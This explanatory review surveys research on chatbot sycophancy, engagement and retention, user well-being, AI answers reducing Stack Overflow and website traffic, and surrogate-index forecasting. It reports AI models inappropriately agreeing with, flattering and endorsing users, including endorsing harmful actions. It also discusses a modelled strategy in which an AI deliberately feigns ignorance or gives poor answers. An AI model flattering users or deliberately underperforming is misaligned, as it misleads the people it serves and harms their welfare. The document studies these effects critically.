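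A feed uses its record of each user to choose among posts, whereas a chatbot's memory of someone's opinions can affect whether it corrects them. If training conversations include information about users' opinions, a model might learn to target the people who reward agreement, as in the experiments where it had access to users' traits or goals.

Memory can make a chatbot agree with a user more, even without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models from five companies a short profile of a simulated user, followed by a message from that user. The profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

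Past conversations had a smaller effect. Without any profile, a long history of personal conversation raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when the history belonged to a different person. A long history of science and coding questions lowered it slightly. The profile mattered less when a long conversation separated it from the user's message. The tests used synthetic profiles and messages designed to invite agreement, so the figures measure how sensitive the models are to such context, not how often a chatbot with memory wrongly agrees with its users.

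## Do people stay with chatbots that please them, and are they better off?

Users may stay longer with a chatbot that learns to please them, or they may tire of it and leave. Retention doesn't show whether they are better off, since people can keep using something that harms them and stop using something that helped. Experiments on one companion app show that choosing replies by users' immediate reactions can raise retention over a month. Two trials of about a month tracked users' well-being, and neither found a clear benefit.

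### Replies chosen to keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to make these chats more engaging. For each message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and a smaller reward model picked the one that users seemed most likely to respond well to. The researchers trained the reward model on what users had done after earlier replies and left the chatbot unchanged.

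They compared three reward models over 30 days. One predicted whether the conversation would continue, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the last whether both would happen. New users got one of these versions or the same chatbot without a reward model. The table shows the changes relative to the chatbot without one:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Users active on day 30 |
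|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

All three versions raised retention, and their advantage grew during the month. But the version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention. A team that chose a version by conversation length would have missed more than half of the possible gain.

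One possible reason is that bad replies drive people away more than excellent ones keep them. Chai's star ratings fit this explanation. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three of four stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one that predicted the full four stars had no clear effect. The researchers did not report retention for these versions.

The gains in retention are relative, so if 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would raise this to about 13%. Irvine and colleagues do not give the actual share. They also did not measure flattery, so the winning replies may have been funnier or more coherent instead. They did not ask users whether the extra time was good for them. Chai's users came to be entertained, and the chatbot ran on GPT-J, a small model from 2021, so the result may not apply to people who want advice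 from a modern assistant.

### What OpenAI's testers came back to

The main evidence on return visits to ChatGPT comes from newspaper reporting. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some anonymously. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company by April 2025.

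That month, OpenAI tested several candidates for an update to GPT-4o. According to four employees, testers preferred the responses of a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH was the sycophantic version that OpenAI released on 25 April and withdrew within days.

If the employees are right, a flattering chatbot increased return visits in a short test. The article does not give the size of the increase or the length of the test. After the release, ChatGPT's most vocal users immediately complained that the flattery was absurd. Their complaints don't necessarily conflict with the test result, because people who complain in public may be a small minority, and many who enjoyed the flattery may not have recognised it.

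OpenAI replaced HH with a version from March called GG. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Those updates included GG, so a milder form of the problem remained. In August OpenAI introduced GPT-5 as the default, and it validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold. Four employees said that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in October that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI told the newspaper that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that it looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

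The goal suggests that OpenAI felt pressure to make ChatGPT more appealing after making it safer, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 had driven users away. Turley also said the company was facing its strongest competition ever, which would be a reason to want more daily users regardless of GPT-5's personality.

### Advice about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tests flattery more directly. It compares 11 language models with people, then reports three experiments on how flattering advice affects those who receive it.

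For the comparison, they measured how often an answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

- On 3,027 requests for advice, human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.
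- On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone or forging a signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, seems to be the average of these three numbers. The rates for advice and harmful actions exclude answers that took no explicit side. This removed most of the data, leaving a typical model with only 885 usable answers to the advice questions. The researchers also counted the ambiguous answers in other ways and report that the models still endorsed users far more often than humans did.

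The models are also no longer current. The tests ran between March and August 2025 and included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, according to the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had blamed the person whose part they were playing. They read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table compares those whom the AI supported with those whom it criticised:

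| | Imagined disputes, varying tone (804 people) | Imagined disputes, varying the supposed author (801) | Real conflicts (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Intention to return, in scale points | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who discussed a real conflict with the supportive chatbot also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, and they trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more. A warm, human-like tone did not change participants' judgements about the dispute. Participants trusted the writer more when told the reply came from a human, but the flattery influenced them about as much when they were told it came from an AI.

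The comparison chatbot makes the size of these effects hard to interpret. According to the preprint, the researchers told it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would want to return to such an adviser, and a chatbot that criticised them tactfully might have done better. The researchers did not include a neutral group because they found that people often took neutral answers as approval.

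The researchers also heard only one side of the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. It is clearer who should have apologised in the imagined disputes, because outsiders had judged them. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

Cheng and colleagues measured the intention to return with one question, asked right after a single session, but retention depends on what people do later. Someone who intends to consult a chatbot about their next quarrel may not have one for months, or may ask a friend instead. The first impression may also wear off. Recruitment also limits the result, because 881 of the 1,713 people who signed up for the real-conflict experiment had no sufficiently similar conflict to discuss.

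### Four weeks of daily conversation

Longer trials can show whether first impressions last. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI. Researchers asked participants to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. Each person used text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

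The final sample included 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled (39%). The researchers excluded anyone who skipped three days in a row within a week, wrote too few messages or was late with the surveys. If people who found the chatbot unpleasant or upsetting dropped out more often, the results could look too favorable.

By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less with other people. Both changes were about 0.02 points, on scales of 1 to 4 and 0 to 5. Everyone used a chatbot, so the changes could equally be due to the season or the holidays.

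Heavier use was associated with worse outcomes. On a scale of 1 to 5, people whose daily use was one standard deviation above average ended up about 0.03 points lonelier, socialised 0.05 points less and were 0.10 points more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. These differences are small, and the researchers did not randomise how much people used the chatbot. Someone who had a bad month might have used it more because they were already lonely.

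The researchers did randomise the type of chatbot, and its effects were less intuitive. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, yet at the same level of use, those with the engaging voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those with text. A more engaging design therefore did not necessarily produce more dependence, but this comparison is hard to interpret because the voice itself made people talk for longer. The apparent benefits of voice disappeared for heavy users.

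In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot tried to build a relationship with the user. They added a fixed pattern to the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model, which let them adjust its behaviour in steps. The behaviour ranged from being cold and formal to joking, claiming to have feelings and experiences, and showing a personal interest in the user.

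In the main trial, researchers asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the trial. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation, and 87% of them completed a final survey a month later. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

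On scales of 0 to 100, the relationship-seeking versions differed from the cold ones as follows, on average over the month:

| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |

Warmer chatbots led colder ones in engagement by 11 points after the first conversation but by only 4 after the twentieth. People gradually tired of the warmer chatbots and got used to the colder ones. If both trends continued linearly, the two would tie after about a dozen more sessions, although such trends often level off. A developer who relied on first conversations would have picked the version that was still ahead after the twentieth, but would have overestimated its advantage at that point almost threefold.

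Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month in every group, and somewhat faster with relationship-seeking chatbots. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between "liking", the pleasure of an experience, and "wanting", the drive to seek it again. This split resembles the conflict between impulse and considered preference that can keep someone scrolling through a feed they no longer enjoy.

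However, much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and they may have been sorry that the study was ending. The extra increase with relationship-seeking chatbots was also barely statistically significant. People's sense that the chatbot understood them declined over the same period, so a deepening relationship probably did not cause the growing sadness.

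The topic of conversation made a clearer difference. People who discussed emotional matters found the chatbot 4.3 points less helpful than those who discussed politics, but reported 8.6 points more reliance on it. The gap in reliance grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

After four weeks, the researchers found no discernible benefit to participants' psychosocial health, although relationship-seeking chatbots had strengthened their intention to seek AI companionship. A few minutes of use a day may be too little to help or harm most adults, and the averages could hide large benefits to some people. The trial tested warmth and friendliness, not agreement with false beliefs or bad decisions, so it can't show what a month of sycophantic advice would do.

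Neither trial provides much evidence about retention. Fang and colleagues paid participants $100 for completing the study, so they had a reason to return that ordinary users don't have. In the British trial, 89% of participants finished, but this similarly reflects willingness to complete a study, and they could not choose their chatbot.

### Users who notice the flattery, and users who miss it

In the British trial, participants liked moderately relationship-seeking chatbots better than the most intense version, so more warmth does not always please people more. The researchers also rated 100 models, and the typical one released in 2025 was on the moderate side of the scale.

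Some people react badly to flattery once they recognise it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from ChatGPT's largest Reddit community between July and December 2025. Some users tested the chatbot by giving it ideas they knew were bad, presenting their own work as someone else's, or asking Claude or Gemini the same question. When ChatGPT praised everything or reversed its position to suit the user, people wrote that they had stopped trusting it.

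Some users who lost trust in ChatGPT kept using it. Many users described ways to make it more critical, such as giving it a stern persona or rephrasing a request. A developer who measured only return visits would count these people as retained, even though they had to work around the product to get an honest answer.

Other users valued the affirmation. People who were isolated or dealing with trauma or poor mental health often sought it as emotional support, and Noshin and colleagues argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. Some of the support these users describe may not be sycophancy, since a chatbot can take someone's distress seriously without agreeing that their family is against them.

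The study can't show how common either reaction is, because the researchers searched for words related to sycophancy, a method that favours people with strong opinions about it. They estimated from word counts that 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern and 1.4% was about addiction. They did not follow individual users, so we don't know whether those who complained stopped using the chatbot or whether those who felt supported were better off months later.

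The reaction to losing GPT-4o shows how attached some people had become to it. When GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025, users protested, and OpenAI kept the old model available. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes that people without AI-related delusions also felt strongly about the change. In January 2026 OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and users objected again. Fortune (2026) reports that many of them disliked the colder personality of GPT-5.2, the newest model.

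OpenAI said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o every day. Fortune estimates this as about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each day in 2025, in which case 0.1% would be at least 200,000 people. Either way, the group is large enough to protest loudly but too small to represent ChatGPT's users in general.

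GPT-4o was no longer the default, and many people never change a default, so the low share does not prove that everyone else preferred the newer models. The protests also don't show whether GPT-4o was good or bad for the people who missed it. They might have been upset because they had lost a useful source of support, or because they had become dependent on it. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how the same people were doing before they started using GPT-4o and some months after losing it.

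### What user numbers leave out

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and 800 million by the autumn. During those months OpenAI released a highly sycophantic version, withdrew it, returned to a milder one and then introduced a model that validated users less. The total grew throughout, so we can't infer from it which version people preferred, let alone which was best for them.

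A chatbot's user count can also hold steady or grow while existing users become less satisfied and leave, because new features, a lower price or a rival's mistakes could attract new people.

A proper comparison of retention would solve that problem, but it still wouldn't measure welfare. Suppose a company gives a frank chatbot to 1,000 people and a flattering one to another 1,000. Three hundred people keep using the frank version, and each gains 2 units of welfare. Four hundred keep using the flattering version, of whom 300 gain 1 unit each and 100 lose 3 units each. The flattering version retains a third more people, but its net benefit is zero, compared with 600 units for the frank one.

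The harm may also affect too few people to noticeably change total usage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite an OpenAI analysis of conversations after GPT-5's release, in which 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million users, these shares amount to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. If everyone in the emotionally attached group stopped using ChatGPT, the number of users would fall by only 0.15%. If they instead used it more because they were unwell, a team might record the increase as a slight improvement.

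These signs do not prove that ChatGPT caused the problems, since some people have psychotic or manic episodes without using a chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Such cases show that people in serious trouble may keep talking to a chatbot, but without a comparison group we can't tell how often doing so makes matters worse.

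Leaving a chatbot, like staying with it, can be a good or a bad sign for the user. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night after a bereavement and stops six months later may have recovered, found better company or given up on getting help, and the retention figure would be the same in each case.

### The long-run figures that are not public

The public evidence on retention and on welfare comes from different people using different chatbots. Chai's paper gives return visits for a month but no absolute retention rates and no measure of well-being. The trials measured well-being, but among people who had agreed to keep using the chatbot.

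Neither OpenAI's posts about the withdrawn ChatGPT update nor the New York Times account gives return rates for HH, for the versions before and after it, or for users who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. OpenAI's published analysis of distress and attachment gives the share of users affected, but not whether the same people improved, got worse or left. OpenAI has the usage records for these comparisons, but it would also have to survey people who stopped using ChatGPT, because they may include both people it helped and people it harmed.

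## Do AI answers reduce the supply of the content they draw on?

A chatbot can satisfy its users and still harm the people whose writing it depends on. A few years ago, a programmer whose code failed might have asked why on a public forum, where thousands of others could later have read the answer. If the programmer asks a chatbot instead, the forum loses that question. Websites also lose visits when a search engine puts a summary at the top of its results. A website may then get too few visits to keep running, and a forum may have fewer people left to answer questions. Less new material would then be published, leaving later AI systems with less to learn from.

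This account rests on three claims: that people visit and post less, that less new content appears as a result, and that AI answers get worse. The evidence for each claim is weaker than for the one before it.

A chatbot can take questions away from a forum without being trained on short-term reward. One trained only to give correct and useful answers would also do this, and perhaps take more of them. The provider's time horizon matters when it decides whether to count a reduced future supply of content as a harm or ignore it.

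### When holding back could pay

Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI*, model a new topic, such as a recently released programming tool, about which an AI system starts with no data. In each round, users take their questions either to the AI or to a human forum. Questions on the forum give the AI data for later rounds, while questions to the AI add nothing. In the paper's main example, a forum answer is always worth 0.5. The value of an AI answer depends on D, the number of rounds' worth of forum questions so far:

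AI quality = 1 − e^(−0.3D)

Users usually choose the better source but sometimes get it wrong. The share who choose an AI that answers everything is:

1 / (1 + e^(10 × (0.5 − AI quality)))

The provider can instead stay silent for a while, which sends everyone to the forum. In practice this could mean claiming to know too little or deliberately giving a poor answer. For ten rounds, the formulas give these results:

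| Round | AI's share, always answering | Value per user | AI's share, silent for four rounds | Value per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.48 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.48 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 59% | 0.52 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 71% | 0.56 | 88% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.67 | 92% | 0.72 |

By round 5, the silent AI has four rounds of data instead of three, and it gives better answers from then on. Users lose a little value in round 4 only, and their total value over the ten rounds is about 8% higher.

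The provider also earns about 5% more by staying silent if its discount factor is 0.9. At 0.8 the two policies earn roughly the same, and at 0.5 staying silent earns about a third less. A provider with a short horizon would therefore answer everything, although both it and its users would do better over the ten rounds if it waited.

But a long horizon alone doesn't make holding back pay. The example assumes that revenue rises with the square of the AI's share, so an 80% share earns four times as much as a 40% share. If revenue rose in proportion to the share, holding back would never pay in this model, however patient the provider. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that holding back always leaves the AI with more data later. All of that data comes from questions the AI didn't answer, so more data means the AI has answered fewer questions in total. In the example, the AI answers 5.4 rounds' worth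 of questions if it holds back and 5.9 if it doesn't.

Competition makes staying silent even less attractive, because a silent chatbot's users may go to a rival chatbot instead of the forum. Taitler and Ben-Porat suggest that providers might then all answer, even if they would all gain from the extra data that silence would bring, but they leave this case for future work.

Old data never loses its value in this model, so answering everything slows the AI's improvement but never makes the AI worse. In an earlier paper, *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024), the AI can get worse. In its main example, an AI answer is worth 3 just after training and loses half its value each round until the provider retrains. The forum is worth 1 if everyone uses it and nothing if nobody does.

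If everyone starts with the AI and the provider never retrains it, average value per user falls from 3 in the first round to 1.4 in the second and 0.6 in the third, below the 1.0 they would get if only the forum existed. After seven rounds, users have received an average of 6.6 each in total, compared with 7 from the forum alone. They don't go back to the forum because it is nearly empty and not worth returning to unless others return too.

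In this example, the most profitable schedule retrains the AI seven times in 20 rounds and leaves users better off than they would be with only the forum. But Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that in other cases the most profitable schedule leaves users worse off. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road can make everyone's journey slower.

Each model includes only part of the loop. In the 2025 model, the forum stays equally useful no matter how few people use it, while in the 2024 model, retraining fully restores the AI even when the forum is almost empty. The parameters are also invented, so the models show that such harm is possible, but not that it is likely.

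### The questions missing from Stack Overflow

The best-studied case is Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona et al., 2023) compares activity there after ChatGPT's release with activity on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable. The paper estimates that weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% relative to these sites.

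The comparison matters because a forum can decline for many reasons. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports a larger fall of 26% in the number of questions with accepted answers, from 212,775 before ChatGPT's release to 157,187 after it, but this simple count includes any decline already under way. People don't seem to have lost interest in online communities generally, since a 2024 study by Burtch and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Code* (2025), found that ChatGPT reduced questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit.

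A question on a forum is new content, so these studies are evidence that people produced less content, not just that they visited less. How much the loss matters depends on which questions disappeared. Losing another question about how to reverse a list would matter little, but the only public discussion of a new bug could be valuable to both programmers and AI systems.

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions from 2020 to 2025. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The shift away from easier questions was clearest in subjects that already had many questions on the site, so probably many of the missing questions had already been answered in some form. Newer subjects still attract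 questions. The share tagged with OpenAI's programming interface rose almost 19-fold, though only to 0.15%.

Han and colleagues conclude that complex and less common knowledge persists. The rise in the share of advanced questions isn't enough to show this without the total number of questions. If the total fell by more than about 72%, the number of advanced questions fell too. Another limitation is that an AI model rated the questions' difficulty, although by a separate measure the code in them had become more complex.

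Basic questions may also have been worth more to a forum than their content suggests, because a beginner who asks one this year may be answering harder questions in five years. If beginners now ask a chatbot and never join the forum, the forum could run short of experts long after the easy questions have disappeared. Nobody could detect that shortage by counting questions over three years.

### Fewer clicks from search results

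Websites that earn money from advertising need visitors. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined the links in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google writes for some searches and usually places above the ordinary results. At least half of the 61,212 addresses cited over 40 days led to pages with advertisements.

The best evidence on lost visits comes from a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 people in the US who used Google on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For some participants, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Others saw Google as usual. More than 95% of both groups did not notice a change or were unsure. For searches that triggered a summary, the results were:

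| | Summary shown | Summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, excluding ads | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on ads per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The summaries therefore reduced clicks by about 38% where they appeared. PPC Land reports that a June 2026 revision of the paper gives the figure as 39.8%. Google showed summaries for about 42% of searches, so the overall reduction was smaller, from 0.64 clicks per search to 0.52, or about 19%.

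The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that did not trigger a summary, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. An earlier Pew Research Center study had no such check. It found that people clicked an ordinary link 8% of the time when they saw a summary (Fortune, 2025) and 15% of the time when they did not (UCLA Anderson Review). But Google may show summaries mainly for questions that need fewer clicks anyway.

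Google disputes that AI Overviews reduce visits to websites. It argues that they make searching easier, which could lead people to search more, and that their links send people to helpful pages. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who were shown AI Overviews did not search noticeably more, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fairly large increase. Total clicks are better evidence. Over two weeks, searches that triggered AI Overviews produced about 16 clicks per person when the overviews were visible and 23.5 when they were hidden, so any extra searching did not make up for the loss.

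Google has also claimed that the remaining visits are higher quality. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report no difference in how long people stayed on the websites they visited or how often they left immediately. Links inside the summaries accounted for only about 8% of all clicks.

Participants gave similar ratings to the quality of Google's results and the ease of finding information, with or without summaries. This is surprising if the summaries save people a lot of effort, though a general survey after two weeks may miss small time savings. The experiment covered only desktop users, and phone users may behave differently.

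### Wikipedia's smaller loss

The effect on Wikipedia seems to be smaller. Google made AI Overviews standard in the US in May 2024 but did not begin to do so in the European Union until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used this delay to compare search visits to English articles with visits to the German and French versions of the same articles, from five months before the US launch to eight months after.

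| Average monthly search visits per article | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

Visits to both the English and German articles fell, so most of the English decline probably had causes other than AI answers, such as the season. But the English articles lost 5.45% of their search visits relative to the German ones, and 4.82% relative to the French ones. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month.

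Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US. If American readers account for the whole effect, and they make up the same share of search visits, the fall among them would be about 14%. The method can't rule out other changes that affected English-language readers more than German- or French-language ones, such as faster growth in chatbot use.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has published a larger and less certain figure. In 2025 it discovered that bots had been posing as human readers. According to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*, it then improved its bot detection and reclassified traffic from March to August. In the revised data, human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The foundation blames both generative AI and social media, and a comparison with the previous year can't separate their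 effects.

### From lost visits to worse answers

Wikipedia carries no advertising, and volunteers write its articles, so losing readers does not directly reduce anyone's income. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation worries fewer visits will mean fewer new volunteers and donors. So far there is little evidence of this. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues, which found that popular new articles lost more readers after ChatGPT's launch if they resembled its output. The study found weaker evidence that people also edited those articles less.

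AI summaries may lead people to post more on some sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which Reddit communities gained comments and commenters after exposure to Google's AI Overviews. The Overviews cite Reddit unusually often, which may bring in people who would not otherwise have found its discussions.

The experiment on Google users measured clicks. Like other experiments on viewers, it could not show whether the people who supply the content, in this case commercial publishers, then produced less. A publisher that loses a fifth of its search visitors might lay off writers, or it might carry on as before because it depends mostly on subscribers.

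The claim that AI answers have got worse for lack of new material remains a conjecture, and none of the studies of Stack Overflow, Wikipedia or Google described here measured it. The effect would be hard to observe because better training methods and other changes improve AI systems at the same time. A shortage of forum posts could slow this improvement without causing a visible decline. Providers may also find substitutes in official documentation, paid experts and their own users' conversations.

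Those conversations are private, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out. A large provider might therefore lose little from the decline of a forum, while the public and smaller competitors lose a source they could all use. Researchers could test for harm by comparing AI answers about equally popular software tools, some released while the forum was busy and others after it had emptied.

### Paying for new work

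To protect future supply, a company could give publishers more control over their content or pay them for it. Google has said it will test new publisher controls in the UK before offering them worldwide, according to Stronach in *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%*. But a summary can still appear without a publisher's pages, so opting out may not bring its visitors back. Publishers that blocked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, did not clearly gain visitors either. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) estimates that traffic fell by about 7% at the 50 largest publishers that blocked crawlers and barely changed at smaller ones, but all these estimates are compatible with no effect.

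Payment could replace some of the lost income. Agarwal and Sen note that it would not replace the chance to turn a visitor into a subscriber, and that small publishers have little power to negotiate. There is also the problem of working out whose content contributed to an answer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, study this for AI-generated music. They propose a royalty rate that depends on how accurately the platform can trace its output to a musician's recordings:

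royalty rate = accuracy of tracing / musician's aversion to risk

The rate is between 0 and 1, and a fixed fee makes up the rest of the payment. With a risk aversion of 2, a musician would get a rate of 0.4 if accuracy were 0.8, but only 0.05 if it were 0.1. In tests with 22 music catalogues, current methods were so inaccurate that a fixed fee was better for nearly everyone. A platform that cared only about its expected profit would choose a fixed fee anyway.

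A fixed fee for existing recordings gives a musician little reason to make new ones unless a later payment depends on them. The fee may also be too small to live on, because in the model the platform only has to match what the musician could earn without the licence, and that amount shrinks as AI music takes more of the market. Suppose a musician needs $25,000 a year to keep recording, and competition from AI music has cut what they could earn without the licence from $30,000 to $15,000. The platform can then obtain the licence for $15,000, which is too little to keep the musician recording.

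Paying a forum raises a different problem because volunteers write its answers. OpenAI made a deal in 2024 to use Stack Overflow's content, but paying the company does not by itself give volunteers a reason to keep answering questions.

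## How can long-run effects be estimated from short tests?

Most companies can't wait six months to learn whether a ranking change was a good idea, so they try to predict its long-run effect on daily active users from a test of about seven days. These predictions require a model of how early behaviour relates to later behaviour, and such models tend to fail for changes that do damage slowly.

### The surrogate index

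The best-known method comes from economics. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two sets of data. The experiment records which version each person got and what they did in the first week, but not what they did six months later. A separate record of past users has both their behaviour in one week and their activity six months on. The method then has three steps:

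1. Use the past users to fit a model that predicts six-month activity from one week's behaviour.
2. Apply the model to everyone in the experiment, which gives each person a predicted chance of being active in six months. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Average the index in each group and take the difference.

If the model is linear, the predicted long-run effect is the sum of the short-run effects, each multiplied by a coefficient. Suppose that, among past users, each extra day of visits in a week goes with a 6-point higher chance of being active six months later, and each extra comment with a 1-point higher chance. A new ranking adds 0.05 days of visits and removes 0.1 comments per user. The predicted effect is 0.05 × 6 − 0.1 × 1 = +0.2 percentage points.

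Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-run results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three other sites. Six quarters of data gave an estimate close to the programme's measured effect on employment over nine years. The estimate's standard error was 35% smaller than with the long-run data, because the index leaves out variation in employment unrelated to the early measures.

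The method relies on three assumptions. First, the groups in the experiment must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. Second, the relationship between early behaviour and the later outcome must be the same for the past users as for the people in the experiment. Third, the change must affect the later outcome only through the measures in the index, so once we know what someone did in the first week, knowing which version they got must not improve our prediction of whether they will still be there in six months.

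Athey and colleagues prove that the two datasets can't be used to test whether these assumptions all hold. A company has to run at least some long experiments to find out. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the index's margins of error leave out the risk that the assumptions are wrong. Its narrow margins can therefore be misleading.

The last assumption is especially hard to meet for product changes. Unlike a training course, which ends, a new ranking keeps affecting users after the seven-day test is over. Two users with identical first weeks could easily have different sixth months if one of them has a worse feed in between.

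### How clickbait can fool the index

Suppose a company's past tests imply that 1% more weekly use means 0.5% more users after six months. A new ranking that favours clickbait raises weekly use by 0.4%, so the index predicts 0.2% more users after six months. But the clickbait also reduces people's trust in the feed, which alone drives away 0.5% of users by then. The true effect is therefore a 0.3% loss of users.

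The calculation was correct, but the earlier tests had mostly raised use by making the feed better, so they were a poor guide to a change that raised use by making the feed more tempting.

Athey and colleagues give a similar example with advertisements. When ads are informative, people who click are more likely to buy, so clicks predict purchases. A clickbait ad gets clicks from people uninterested in the product, so a prediction based on clicks overestimates purchases. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would probably reduce this error, because disappointed visitors leave quickly.

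The same remedy could work for the feed. Suppose the index also included clicks that people abandon within seconds, and past tests implied 0.1% fewer users for every 1% increase in these clicks. If the clickbait ranking raised abandoned clicks by 5%, the prediction would be 0.2% − 0.5% = −0.3%, which is correct. However, the company could have learned the coefficient for abandoned clicks only from tests that changed the number of these clicks and ran long enough to show the effect on users.

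People can also correct a prediction by hand. Sign reversals seem to be rare overall but more common with changes to quality signals, so a team that knows its change promotes clickbait has good reason to distrust a small predicted gain.

### Why the simplest surrogate is hard to beat

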